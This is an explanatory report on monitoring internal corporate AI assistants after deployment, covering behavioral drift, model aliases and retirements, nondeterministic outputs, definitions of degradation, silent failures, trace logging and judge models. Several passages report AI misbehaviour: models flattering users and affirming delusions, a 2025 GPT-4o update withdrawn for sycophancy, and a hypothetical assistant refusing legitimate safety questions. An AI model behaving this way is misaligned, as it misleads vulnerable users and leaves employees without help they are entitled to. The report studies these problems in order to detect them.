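# Monitoring the behavior of internal corporate AI tools after deployment

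## What an internal AI tool consists of and what can change in it

An internal AI tool is an assistant or agent that a company provides to its own staff, whether it bought the product or built it in-house. Many companies use these tools for searching internal documents, drafting text, writing code and answering support questions. The deploying company is the one whose employees use the tool. The provider is the firm that trains or serves the underlying language model. The product layer is everything built around that model (standing instructions, default settings, document search, connections to other software).

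A tool that passed its tests at launch may behave differently six months later, without any error message or announcement. Behavioral drift is a change over time in how the tool responds to the same kinds of request, for better or worse. Degradation is drift that makes the tool serve its users less well.

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as report AI 800-4. The report defines post-deployment monitoring broadly as any measurement, continuous or not, of an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, once the system is at least partly operational. Rao, Keller and colleagues started with 23 papers and followed citations until they had 87. They also held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more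 than ten federal agencies. The report describes what practitioners find difficult about monitoring but does not measure how often problems occur.

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure), human factors (whether the outputs are good and the system is transparent to people), security, compliance, and large-scale impacts on human flourishing. Functionality, which includes drift, and human factors, which include how employees phrase their questions and interpret the answers, matter most for ordinary quality at work. Human factors may be less explored than functionality, since they took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature.

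### One request, step by step

Halden Pumps is a fictional manufacturer with 3,000 employees. A small team at the company has built an assistant that answers questions from internal documents such as the travel policy, HR rules, warranty terms and machine manuals. The assistant runs on a model that Halden rents from a provider. A service technician asks it, "How long do I have to file expenses for a trip abroad?"

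Halden's software first assembles a text for the model. The text starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions to answer only from company documents, link the source, and send tax questions to payroll. Halden's engineers wrote these instructions, and employees normally never see them. Below the system prompt, the software may add stored memory, which consists of notes from earlier conversations, such as that this technician belongs to the Danish branch. In the next step, called retrieval, the software searches an index of Halden's documents, cut into passages, and picks the handful that best match the question. It then sends the instructions, notes, passages and question to the model together.

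The model can respond with a tool call, which is a structured request for Halden's software to do something in another system. In this case, the model requests a lookup of the technician's contract in the HR database. The software runs the lookup, appends the result and calls the model again. The model then generates the answer: 30 days after return, with a link to the travel policy.

Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation. In *AI Assurance*, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), practitioners at the consultancy Thoughtworks, stress that retrieval and generation fail in different ways. If retrieval brings up the wrong passages, the answer reads well but is wrong or incomplete. If generation fails, the model has the right passage but ignores or embellishes it. An answer of "60 days" to the technician could come from an outdated policy in the index or from a misreading of the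 current one, and the two look the same on the screen.

Nearly every part of this path can change after launch, and different people control the parts.

| Part | Who can change it | How the change arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model behind an alias | Provider | Step |
| Pinned version at retirement | Provider or cloud host sets the date | Step |
| Automatic model selection | Cloud host or software vendor | Step |
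| Serving software and hardware | Provider or cloud host | Step, usually small |
| Default settings, such as reasoning effort | Provider or software vendor | Step |
| Connected tools | Owners of the other systems | Step |
| System prompt | Deploying company's engineers | Small steps that add up |
| Document index | Engineers and everyone who writes documents | Gradual aging; a step at each rebuild |
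| Stored memory | Employees, through use | Gradual, different for each person |
| Users and their questions | Employees and managers | Mostly gradual |

### The model and its name

Halden's software requests a model by name. A pinned version is a name that should always return the same model, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a different model. One alias, chat-latest, points to the model used in ChatGPT, OpenAI's consumer product. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI released chat-latest on May 5, 2026, and had updated it four times by October 7. OpenAI recommends other names for production use.

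The spelling of a model name does not show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the latest dated version and claude-sonnet-4-6 as a pinned version, although both names have the same format. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a single undated name under a heading that covers both kinds.

Pinning works until the provider retires the version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialized variants, and warns that previews may get as little as two weeks. The actual notice can be shorter, as on October 14, 2026, when OpenAI gave pinned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days, which is what Claude Opus 4.5 got on November 23. The GPT-5 version dated August 7, 2025 shuts down on December 11, 2026,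 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, dated September 29, 2025, stopped on November 30. Pinned versions have thus recently remained available for about fourteen to sixteen months from the date in their names, which leaves less time for a company that adopts one late.

What happens when a model is retired depends on where the company rents it. On Anthropic's own platform, requests to a retired model fail, so the change is obvious. In Microsoft's cloud, each standard deployment has one of three upgrade policies: never upgrade automatically, upgrade when a new default version appears, or upgrade when the current version expires. Under the first policy, the tool stops working at retirement. Under the other two, it quietly switches to a different model and keeps running. Whoever filled in the deployment form chose between these outcomes, perhaps without realizing it. Microsoft emails the subscription's owners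 about retirements, but the technician at Halden is not on that list.

Some tools have no single model to pin because they use a model router, software that picks a model for each request from a pool. According to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026), Microsoft's router gained Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family in one refresh and lost four older models. Customers on the default configuration got the new pool without redeploying anything or getting a new version number. A company can avoid automatic additions by choosing a subset of models, because Microsoft leaves new models out of the subset until the company adds them. Every response also includes the name of the selected model, so a company that saves this field can later check which model handled each request.

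When a company buys an assistant, the vendor makes these choices. In January 2026, Microsoft moved the custom agents in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to GPT-5.1 without any action by administrators. The choice between a fast model and a reasoning model was also automatic. Claude became Copilot's default in Excel and PowerPoint in May, according to IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* (2026), and in July Microsoft named GPT-5.6 the preferred model across its office applications. Microsoft had not said whether this reversed the May defaults, so an administrator could not tell from the announcement which model would handle a given spreadsheet.

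### Same model, different service

The software that runs a model can change even when the model is properly pinned. Anthropic guarantees fixed weights (the numbers that training produced) for each model name, but not a fixed request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic. It says that updates to these occasionally cause minor differences in behavior, and that such an update is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to act differently.

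Some of the differences are significant. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images, without changing the models' names. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If Halden's technicians had been photographing nameplates to identify pumps, they would have had worse answers for those three days. Other serving changes have no reported effect on answers. In February, OpenAI made two GPT-5.2 models about 40% faster and stated that the weights were unchanged.

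Defaults are easier to overlook, because a company that never set a value has no record of it. One example is reasoning effort, which controls how much intermediate work a model does before it answers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it listed a default effort of "medium" among the key updates, so a customer who had left the setting empty got that level with the new model. Since December 2025, Copilot has defaulted to an automatic mode in which the software determines how long to reason, unless the employee picks another mode (Microsoft, 2025).

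### What the company and its employees change

Halden's engineers own the system prompt and edit it when someone complains. They add a line requiring a disclaimer because Legal wants one, a 100-word cap because managers find the answers too long, and a line requiring the full text of any clause because the warranty team wants it. After a year the prompt has forty such additions, and some conflict. Badagi and colleagues warn that a prompt change that improves 90% of cases may harm the other 10% (the figures are illustrative). Each edit is a separate change with an author and a date, but together the edits can look like gradual drift. Providers can also force an edit. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the end date for prompts stored on its platform, and customers had to move the text into their own code.

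The document index goes out of date even when no one changes it. If Halden cuts the filing deadline from 30 days to 14 after the indexing job has stopped running, the assistant will keep answering "30 days" and linking to the old policy. If 2% of the documents change each month and the index never refreshes, about 22% of its documents will be out of date after a year (1 − 0.98¹²). Stored memory goes out of date in the same way. When the technician moves to Norway, the note about the Danish branch remains.

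The mix of users also shifts. Suppose the assistant answers 90% of policy questions well but only 60% of questions about machine manuals. Head office staff start using it first, and a tenth of the questions are about manuals. Later the workshop staff join, and that share rises to half. The overall rate of good answers falls from 87% to 75%, even though the assistant answers each question as well as before. On a chart of average quality, this looks like behavioral drift, though strictly it is not. Companies may also have trouble seeing the mix. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops complained of not knowing who uses which systems, including on personal devices.

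These accounts of aging indexes, accumulated patches and shifting users are inferred from how such tools work rather than from measurements, but they suggest where to look when a tool on a pinned model slowly gets worse over months. The model's weights are fixed, so the cause is more likely to be in the documents, the prompt, the memory or the users.

The shape of the curve is not conclusive either, because an abrupt change can look gradual. Microsoft schedules its automatic upgrades region by region, so a company with deployments in several regions would see its average shift over the whole rollout. A router that sends a growing share of requests to a new model would have the same effect.

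### Different answers from an unchanged system

Two technicians can ask the assistant the same question on the same morning, with nothing changed in between, and get different answers. The main reason is deliberate. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each point it computes a score z for every possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

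p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over all candidate tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. If the only candidates are "30" and "thirty" and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0, the software by convention always chooses the highest-scoring token, which should make the output repeatable.

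A language model often doesn't give the same output for the same input, even when it is set to always pick the most likely token. Computers round at every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size or the type of chip can change that order. The effect is tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks, and that choice then affects every later token.

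Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models twenty or thirty times each. At temperature 0, gpt-4o-mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, produced distinct outputs equal to 24% of the runs, or roughly seven different texts in thirty. The figure was 9% for llama3.1-8b on a local machine. At temperature 0.7, it was about 99% for both. These are old, small models, and the measure counts any change of wording as a new answer. At temperature 0, the word overlap between gpt-4o-mini's answers averaged 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the differences were probably harmless rephrasing. Nicholson did not test the causes and relies on earlier work that attributes the variation to batching and hardware.

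Halden may not be able to reduce the variation by lowering the temperature. OpenAI doesn't allow a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic removed the setting from the October 21, 2026 version of its programming interface. With these models, a company has to expect a tool's answers to vary even when nothing in the tool has changed, so one odd reply to the technician is weak evidence of a change.

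## What counts as degradation, and when a failure is silent

Suppose Halden has collected enough replies to rule out chance, and the assistant does answer differently than it did in the spring. The assistant has changed, but it has degraded only if it now serves employees less well. Even then, the model has not lost a capability if it can still give the old answers when employees phrase their requests differently. Separately, a failure is silent if it sets off no technical alarm and nobody outside the company sees it. Much of the argument about whether models "get worse" comes from confusing change, degradation, loss of capability and silent failure.

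### Measuring change

The broadest definition of change is statistical. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) treats a model service as a probability distribution over responses. Two services, or one service on two dates, are the same only if their distributions are equal for every prompt. A difference counts whether it comes from a new model or a new type of chip. By this standard, almost any update is a change, including many that no employee could notice.

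A company usually cares more about what happens to each request. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for weighing the costs and risks of deployed language models, define drift between consecutive versions of a system as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_t+1(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the tool's usual traffic, and g_t(x) is the type of outcome that version t produces: answer, decline, pass to a person, or authorize an action. The company estimates D by running both versions on a fixed set of requests and counting how many outcomes differ. If Halden replays 200 requests and 12 have a different outcome, D is about 6%.

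D alone does not measure harm. It is 6% whether the 12 requests are ordinary questions that the assistant used to decline and now answers correctly, or requests for colleagues' salaries that it used to decline and now grants. Abbas and colleagues point this out, and add that D misses any change in content within one outcome type. If the assistant starts telling technicians "60 days" instead of "30 days", both replies count as "answer" and D stays at zero.

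Halden could define outcomes more finely, for example by comparing the deadline given in each reply. That would catch the 60 days, but finer categories also pick up more random variation. If any difference in wording counted as a different outcome, the unchanged models that Nicholson tested at temperature 0.7 would have a D of nearly 100%.

D therefore needs a baseline, which a null test provides by comparing an unchanged system with itself. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to opinion questions differed between its March and June versions. When run twice, the March version disagreed with itself on 2.8% of the questions and the June version on 7.0%, so most of the 27% was real change. Such baselines are rare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls these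 two figures the closest published counterpart to its own null test.

### Gains and losses in the same update

To tell whether a changed answer is a degradation, someone has to decide which answers are right. An answer can change from wrong to right, from right to wrong, or from one wrong answer to another. A change from right to wrong is called a negative flip, a term from image recognition. Published rates of negative flips are not always comparable, because papers calculate them differently. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides the number of negative flips by all test cases, while *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides it by the cases that the old version got right. If the old version answered 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one gets 40 of those 800 wrong, the rate is 4% by the first definition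 and 5% by the second.

The change in accuracy is the share of newly right answers minus the share of newly wrong ones, so a small net change can hide many answers that switched between right and wrong. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the answers therefore went from right to wrong, and up to 4.0% went from wrong to right.

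The same happens with recent models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 benchmark questions 50 times. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a significance test. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse while 11.3% got reliably better. All nine of their comparisons showed both gains and losses. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to check for noise, they almost never found a change that met their criteria.

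These percentages are probably too high for an assistant that answers questions about travel expenses. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models could still improve or decline, and rejected several popular ones where most questions were too easy or too hard to show any change. *MUSCLE* (2024), which studied older models, found more negative flips when the overall improvement was smaller. A minor update can therefore be unsafe even if it slightly raises the average score.

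A company also needs more than correct answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) uses "behavioral drift" for unintended changes that can violate what is expected of an application, which is close to what this report calls degradation. It argues that the deploying company has to write those expectations down, with thresholds, because the provider can't know them. For example, a company might require that every reply meant for another program follow a fixed format, and that no generated code fail a security test.

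### The dispute over GPT-4

The best-known study of drift shows how hard it can be to say what has become worse. Chen and colleagues tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, with the temperature at 0.1 to limit randomness. One task was to decide whether a number is prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version skipped the reasoning and just answered yes or no.

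For the coding task, the researchers sent the models' replies to 50 easy programming problems straight to an automatic grader. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, although the prompt asked for code only. When the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%, so the code itself had improved.

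Those figures come from the final version of the paper. In the first version, from July 2023, Chen and colleagues reported a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4% on prime numbers, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was deteriorating. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study showed a change in behavior, not a loss of capability. In their account, a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which is long and expensive and which the provider does not repeat for the same model. Cheaper fine-tuning then shapes how the model responds, and can bring out or suppress a capability.

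Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the prime-number test. All 500 numbers were originally prime, so "yes" was always the correct answer. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing, but in opposite directions. They also criticized the study for not checking whether the code was correct once the extra text was removed.

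The final version added 500 composite numbers and the check on cleaned-up code. The coding result supports the objection. The result for primes is weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes in March and had lost the ability by June. The March version scored 84% on the balanced set, where always guessing "prime" would score 50%, but the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that recognized only these and called everything else prime would also score about 84%, though the match could be a coincidence.

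The distinction between changed behavior and lost capability doesn't reduce the damage to a company whose workflow broke. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the two can affect users in much the same way, and that it is "little comfort" to hear that the capability still exists. The developer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had become worse, but thought the lack of release notes might matter more, since nobody can build dependable software on something that changes without documentation.

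It does help with the repair. A company that saw only the fall from 52% to 10% might have dropped a model that had become better at programming, when a few lines of code to strip the formatting would have solved the problem. If no change of prompt or format brings the old results back, the company needs a different model. The test can show that a capability remains, but failing to find a prompt that works doesn't prove the capability is gone. And when a provider points an alias at a separately trained model, capabilities can change along with behavior, so the argument from pretraining no longer applies.

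In 2026, Xu and Wu scored replies to instruction-following questions both strictly and loosely, where the loose score ignores certain surface formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by only 0.04. Xu and Wu treat the strict score as the main one because a reply that software can't read is as useless to it as a wrong one. That is true of a program that passes replies to Halden's HR database, but a technician reading the reply on a phone would hardly notice the difference in formatting.

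### One name, two behaviors

Chen and colleagues compared versions with different names, so their study does not show that a model changed under a fixed name. Chishti and colleagues misread the study when they say the fall in runnable code happened without a version change.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model's behavior changed but its name did not. The study examined how ChatGPT responds to people with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. A second language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, each starting from one of 14 opening messages, and a language model acting as a judge model rated ChatGPT's replies. Negative behaviors included flattery and treating a delusion as true, and positive ones included pushback and referring the user to help. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior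 as positive. In early October, under the same model name, that ratio was roughly reversed.

The August data came from an earlier benchmark, SpiralBench, so a difference in the test setup might explain the reversal. That is less likely because ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds. Fourteen conversations per round is a small sample, but the reversal was very large.

The name was gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that OpenAI documented as pointing to whatever version ChatGPT was using. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had updated that version on October 3 to respond better to people in distress. On a deliberately difficult mental health test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93%. Kirgis and colleagues probably detected this update, although the only evidence for the connection is the dates.

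On a test of short factual questions, the same update lowered accuracy from 46% to 44% and raised the rate of made-up answers from 49% to 52%. Chance may explain part of these small differences. If they are real, the update made the model slightly worse for people who rely on its memory for facts, while making it much better for people in a mental health crisis. Zou, who co-wrote the 2023 study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is very difficult to say in general whether such models are getting better or worse.

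Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behavior through the programming interface as in the ChatGPT product, although OpenAI presented the underlying model as the same. Halden's assistant has its own product layer, so a published test of the model may be a poor guide to how the assistant behaves.

### Hard cases

**Answers become shorter.** On May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses, and its *Model Release Notes* present this as an improvement. The update helps a technician who wants a filing deadline, but it may remove the part that matters to the warranty team, which needs the full text of a clause. A change in length shows only that something has changed, so Halden has to check whether the answers still contain what each group needs.

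**Refusals rise.** D catches this because the outcome type changes from "answer" to "decline". Whether it is degradation depends on which questions are refused. Between March and June 2023, the share of a set of sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, which was desirable because it wasn't supposed to answer them. Over the same months, its response rate on opinion surveys fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. That would ruin a tool for simulating survey respondents but wouldn't affect Halden. If the assistant began to refuse questions about handling toxic pump fluids, though, technicians would have to look up the answers themselves. Abbas and colleagues note that declining has little consequence for the operator because the user is left with the unfinished work.

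**The overall average can stay the same while one department's results get worse.** Suppose head office asks 900 questions a week and the workshop asks 100. The share of good answers rises from 88% to 90% for head office and falls from 80% to 62% for the workshop. The overall share is 87.2% both before and after, so it does not show that the workshop's tool has degraded. Kaplan found a similar problem when he fine-tuned small models on harmful advice. The drift was concentrated in a few kinds of behavior, and a single overall score would not have shown it. Weighting every question equally can also mislead, since one wrong promise about a warranty may do more harm than fifty clumsy emails.

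**Employees have learned to word their questions to avoid a fault.** Say the assistant began to confuse two pump series in March, and by May the technicians were all including the serial number and "ignore the older series" in every question. Their answers are good again, so any score based on real traffic has recovered. The tool is still degraded, because the technicians now do extra work and a new colleague who doesn't know the trick gets wrong answers. Halden could detect this by testing the assistant with questions worded as a newcomer would ask them.

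Workarounds also make the next update riskier. Badagi and colleagues describe a prompt as a behavioral specification that a different model may interpret differently. They add that one question often passes through several model calls, such as a safety check, a query rewrite, and the answer. A phrase that technicians found by trial and error may stop working if any of those steps changes, even if the original fault is gone.

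**The travel policy changes and the assistant doesn't.** As in the earlier example of an outdated index, the deadline is now 14 days but the assistant still answers "30 days". Every reply is the same as last month, so D is zero however finely Halden defines the outcomes. The technician still files too late. Defining degradation as harmful drift in the tool is therefore too narrow. What matters is the share of acceptable answers,

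q_t = Pr[a_t(x) ∈ A_t(x)]

where a_t(x) is the answer the tool gives at time t and A_t(x) is the set of answers that are acceptable at that time. This share can fall because the answers change or because the acceptable set does. Here only the set has moved.

Fixed tests can make outdated answers harder to find. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) sensibly recommends rerunning a frozen set of test questions after major updates to the documents, and looking for new factual errors instead of requiring identical text. But if a policy changes from 30 days to 14 and the answer key stays frozen too, the test will pass the outdated answer and fail the correct one. Whoever changes the policy therefore needs to make sure the answer key is updated as well.

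### Silent to whom?

A technical alarm is an error or alert that software raises without anyone having to judge the answer. An outside witness is someone outside the deploying company who can see the failure. A failure can have either, both or neither.

| | Outsiders can see it | Only the company can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical alarm | A provider starts rejecting a type of request that used to work | The company's own software cannot read a reply |
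| No technical alarm | A public chatbot starts flattering its users | The internal assistant gives an outdated deadline |

Within one hour on September 24, 2025, the one-token requests that Chauvin and colleagues were sending to GPT-4.1 models through the model marketplace OpenRouter began to fail, with an error message stating a 16-token minimum. This was a public alarm, because anyone who sent such requests would have seen the same message.

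Chen and colleagues tested a program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and expected replies in a fixed format. In one case, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer but put it in the wrong format, and the program reported that it could not parse the output. In an internal tool, that message would go to a log that the company's engineers could read but outsiders could not.

Public chatbots can fail without triggering an alarm, but millions of users can still see the failure. Kirgis and colleagues recount how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users so much that many complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update after a week. Three Anthropic bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025, without any change to its interface, also became public.

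The outdated travel deadline set off no alarm, because the software reported no error and the reply was fluent and linked to a real document. Only employees who happened to know the new policy could have noticed the mistake. A failure can be silent in this sense even if employees notice it and complain. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications built on language models, regressions after model updates go undetected until users complain. Complaints about an internal tool stay inside the company, so a database of public incidents would not contain them.

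The same fault can belong in different cells, depending on where it occurs. The formatting marks that GPT-4 added to its code cause an error if a program runs the code directly, but not if an employee pastes it into a document. A company can also move a failure to another cell, for instance by adding a check that compares each deadline in a reply with the current policy.

Failures also differ in how much of them outsiders can see. OpenAI made the cause public when it announced its image bug in September 2026, but if a Halden technician had misidentified a pump during those three days, that mistake would not have been visible outside the company. If the assistant drafts a letter that promises a customer the wrong warranty period, the customer sees the mistake but doesn't know that an AI tool made it.

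## Logging: what to record and what it reveals

Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a Halden technician that he has 60 days to file his expenses, and he files too late. By the time he complains, the request is weeks old. The engineers can ask the same question again, but the documents, the prompt or the model may have changed, and even an unchanged tool can answer the same question differently. To find the cause, they need a trace, the stored record of that one request. A large collection of traces also shows how the tool's behavior changes from month to month, including faults that nobody reported.

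### The fields of a trace

A useful trace contains the question and everything else that shaped the answer.

| Field | What the engineers cannot find out without it |
| --- | --- |
| Time, request number and conversation number | Whether the fault began before or after a known change |
| Model requested and model that answered | Whether an alias or a router switched models |
| Version of the system prompt | Whether one of Halden's own edits caused the fault |
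| Settings, including reasoning effort | Whether a new default changed the answers |
| Stored memory that the software inserted | Why two technicians get different answers to one question |
| Retrieved passages and their document versions | Whether the search or the model was at fault |
| Tool calls, with what went in and what came back | Whether another system supplied wrong data |
| Output, before and after Halden's software processed it | Whether the model or Halden's own code cut off an answer |
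| User group, such as workshop or head office | Whether one department is worse off, or the mix of users has shifted |

These fields make the 60-day case quick to diagnose. If the retrieved passage comes from an old travel policy that allowed 60 days, the index is out of date. If the passage gives 30 days and the output gives 60, the model introduced the error. If the HR database returned someone else's contract, the assistant may have applied the rule for another branch.

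A file name is of little use once someone has overwritten the file, so the trace should contain the passage itself or a version number that can be used to find it. If Halden leaves a setting at its default, the log won't record the value, so the engineers should set each value explicitly. The requested model name stays the same when an alias is moved to another model, so the trace also needs the model name from the response. If the response only repeats the alias, the switch can't be detected from the trace.

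Even with a full trace, the engineers may not be able to regenerate the old answer, because the output varies between runs and the old model may no longer be available. The trace also usually lacks the model's reasoning, which many providers hide or summarize. If Halden buys a finished assistant, the vendor decides which of these fields the company can see.

### OpenTelemetry and the lack of a settled format

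OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for programs to report what they are doing. It calls the record of one step, such as a document search or a model call, a span, and the spans of one request make up a trace. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields, so that one company's software can read another's logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the span for a call to a generative model, and separate conventions cover agents.

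The conventions include most of the fields in the table, but some are recent additions. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added a standard event for evaluation results and more detail on tool calls, version 1.40 gave retrieval its own span, and version 1.41 added reasoning tokens. As of May 2026, the conventions still all had "Development" status, which means names can change. In June, the project moved them to their own repository, which had no official release as of August 21, as Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*.

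A company that builds on an unfinished standard can mistake a change in its logs for a change in its tool. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the field for the provider's name from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name". OpenTelemetry lets existing logging software keep emitting the older conventions by default, so two of Halden's teams could both follow the standard and still produce logs that don't match. A chart that uses the old name would drop to zero when a team switched. Some products don't use the standard names. A post on Vercel's developer forum, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, complains that the company's AI development kit writes prompts and replies under its own names, so monitoring products such as Langfuse can't read them without a custom adapter.

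A bigger problem is that OpenTelemetry doesn't record the text of instructions, questions and answers by default, because it may be sensitive. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that debugging a bad answer usually requires reading the prompt and the reply, whereas debugging a slow database query rarely requires reading the data. A company that installs the logging with its default settings may have months of model names, response times and token counts, but no way to find out what the assistant told the technician.

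### Counting

The easiest measures to collect don't require judging whether an answer is right. A program can go through each day's traces and count the words per answer, the refusals, the replies that break a required format and the tool calls. If the assistant used to look up the employee's contract for 40% of travel questions and now does so for 5%, the engineers know where to start investigating before anyone reads an answer.

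Format errors are easy to count because a program either can parse a reply or can't. Refusals are harder to count because a simple counter searches for phrases like "I can't help with that", and a new model may decline in different words. The count then falls even though the assistant refuses just as often. Having a person read some of the replies that the counter did not flag helps catch these misses, particularly after a model change.

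Counts also move when the questions do. When the workshop staff joined in the earlier example, the overall share of good answers fell from 87% to 75%. Halden can remove this effect by calculating the rate for each type of question separately and combining the rates with fixed weights:

R_t = Σ w(k) · r(k,t)

Here r(k,t) is the rate for question type k in month t, and w(k) is that type's share of questions in a reference month. With the first month's weights (90% policy, 10% manuals), the figure stays at 87% after the workshop joins. The same formula works for refusals, length or tool calls. It can't correct for questions that become harder within a type, and it works only if the logs include the question type or user group.

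### Signs of trouble in use

Employees who are unhappy with an answer often don't complain, but instead rephrase the question, ask for a new answer, give up, or turn to a person. Halden could measure how often an employee asks a similar question within five minutes, or how often a conversation with the assistant leads to an HR help desk ticket the same day.

Each of these signals is ambiguous on its own. A technician who leaves after a single answer may have found what he needed or lost patience. A second question may be a correction or a natural follow-up. The number of handovers to a person depends on how easy the handover button is to find. Looking at several signals together helps. If rephrasing, retries and help-desk tickets for the same kind of question all rise in the same week, a harmless explanation is less likely.

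Logs can also change because users do. In April 2026, developers on the forum Hacker News argued about whether Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. One of them, in the thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* (2026), compared his messages from the last seven days with those from the previous 21 and found 2.1 times as many expletives per message. "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," he wrote. The count is consistent with either explanation, and reading that a tool is getting worse may well make someone less patient with it.

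A more serious weakness is that people react only to faults they can see. The technician who gets an outdated deadline has no reason to rephrase his question, so his conversation looks successful by every measure in this group. Signs of trouble in use therefore help find evasive, slow or disobedient answers but often miss convincing wrong ones, which probably do more damage in a tool for looking up rules.

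### Scoring a sample

To find convincing wrong answers, someone has to check answers against the facts. Halden can't check all of them, so it draws a sample. The sample should be random, because complaints don't show how common faults are. If reviewers find 85% of 200 randomly chosen answers acceptable, the true share is probably between 80% and 90%. Only about 20 of those answers would come from a department that asks a tenth of the questions, so Halden would have to sample small departments more heavily to learn much about them.

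*Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant* (Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) presents Adobe's scheme for organizing what such reviews find. The assistant has many components, which several teams change at the same time. The scheme treats each wrong answer as a potentially significant incident. It sorts errors with a hierarchical severity framework and attributes them to components, so that each component has its own error rate. The scheme also covers how the teams build and maintain benchmarks, including how they avoid tuning the assistant too closely to the test questions and how they check whether a change to one component affects the others.

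Attributing errors to their causes can reveal changes that don't show in the total. In a made-up example, 20 of 200 sampled answers at Halden are wrong in May: 12 because of retrieval, 5 because of the model and 3 because of the HR lookup. In June, 20 are wrong again, but retrieval accounts for 6, the model for 12 and the lookup for 2. The index may have improved while the model got worse. With counts this small, the shift could also be chance, so Halden would want a larger sample before acting. A severity level for each error would also show whether the mistakes had become more serious. Reviewers can attribute errors this way only if the traces contain the retrieved passages and the tool results.

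Human review is slow, so many companies have a judge model score live answers. The judge typically receives the question, the answer, the retrieved passages and scoring instructions, and these inputs limit which errors it can detect. If the index contains the old travel policy, a judge that sees only the retrieved passage will approve an answer with the outdated deadline, because the answer matches the passage. To catch the error, the judge needs the current policy from a source that doesn't depend on the index.

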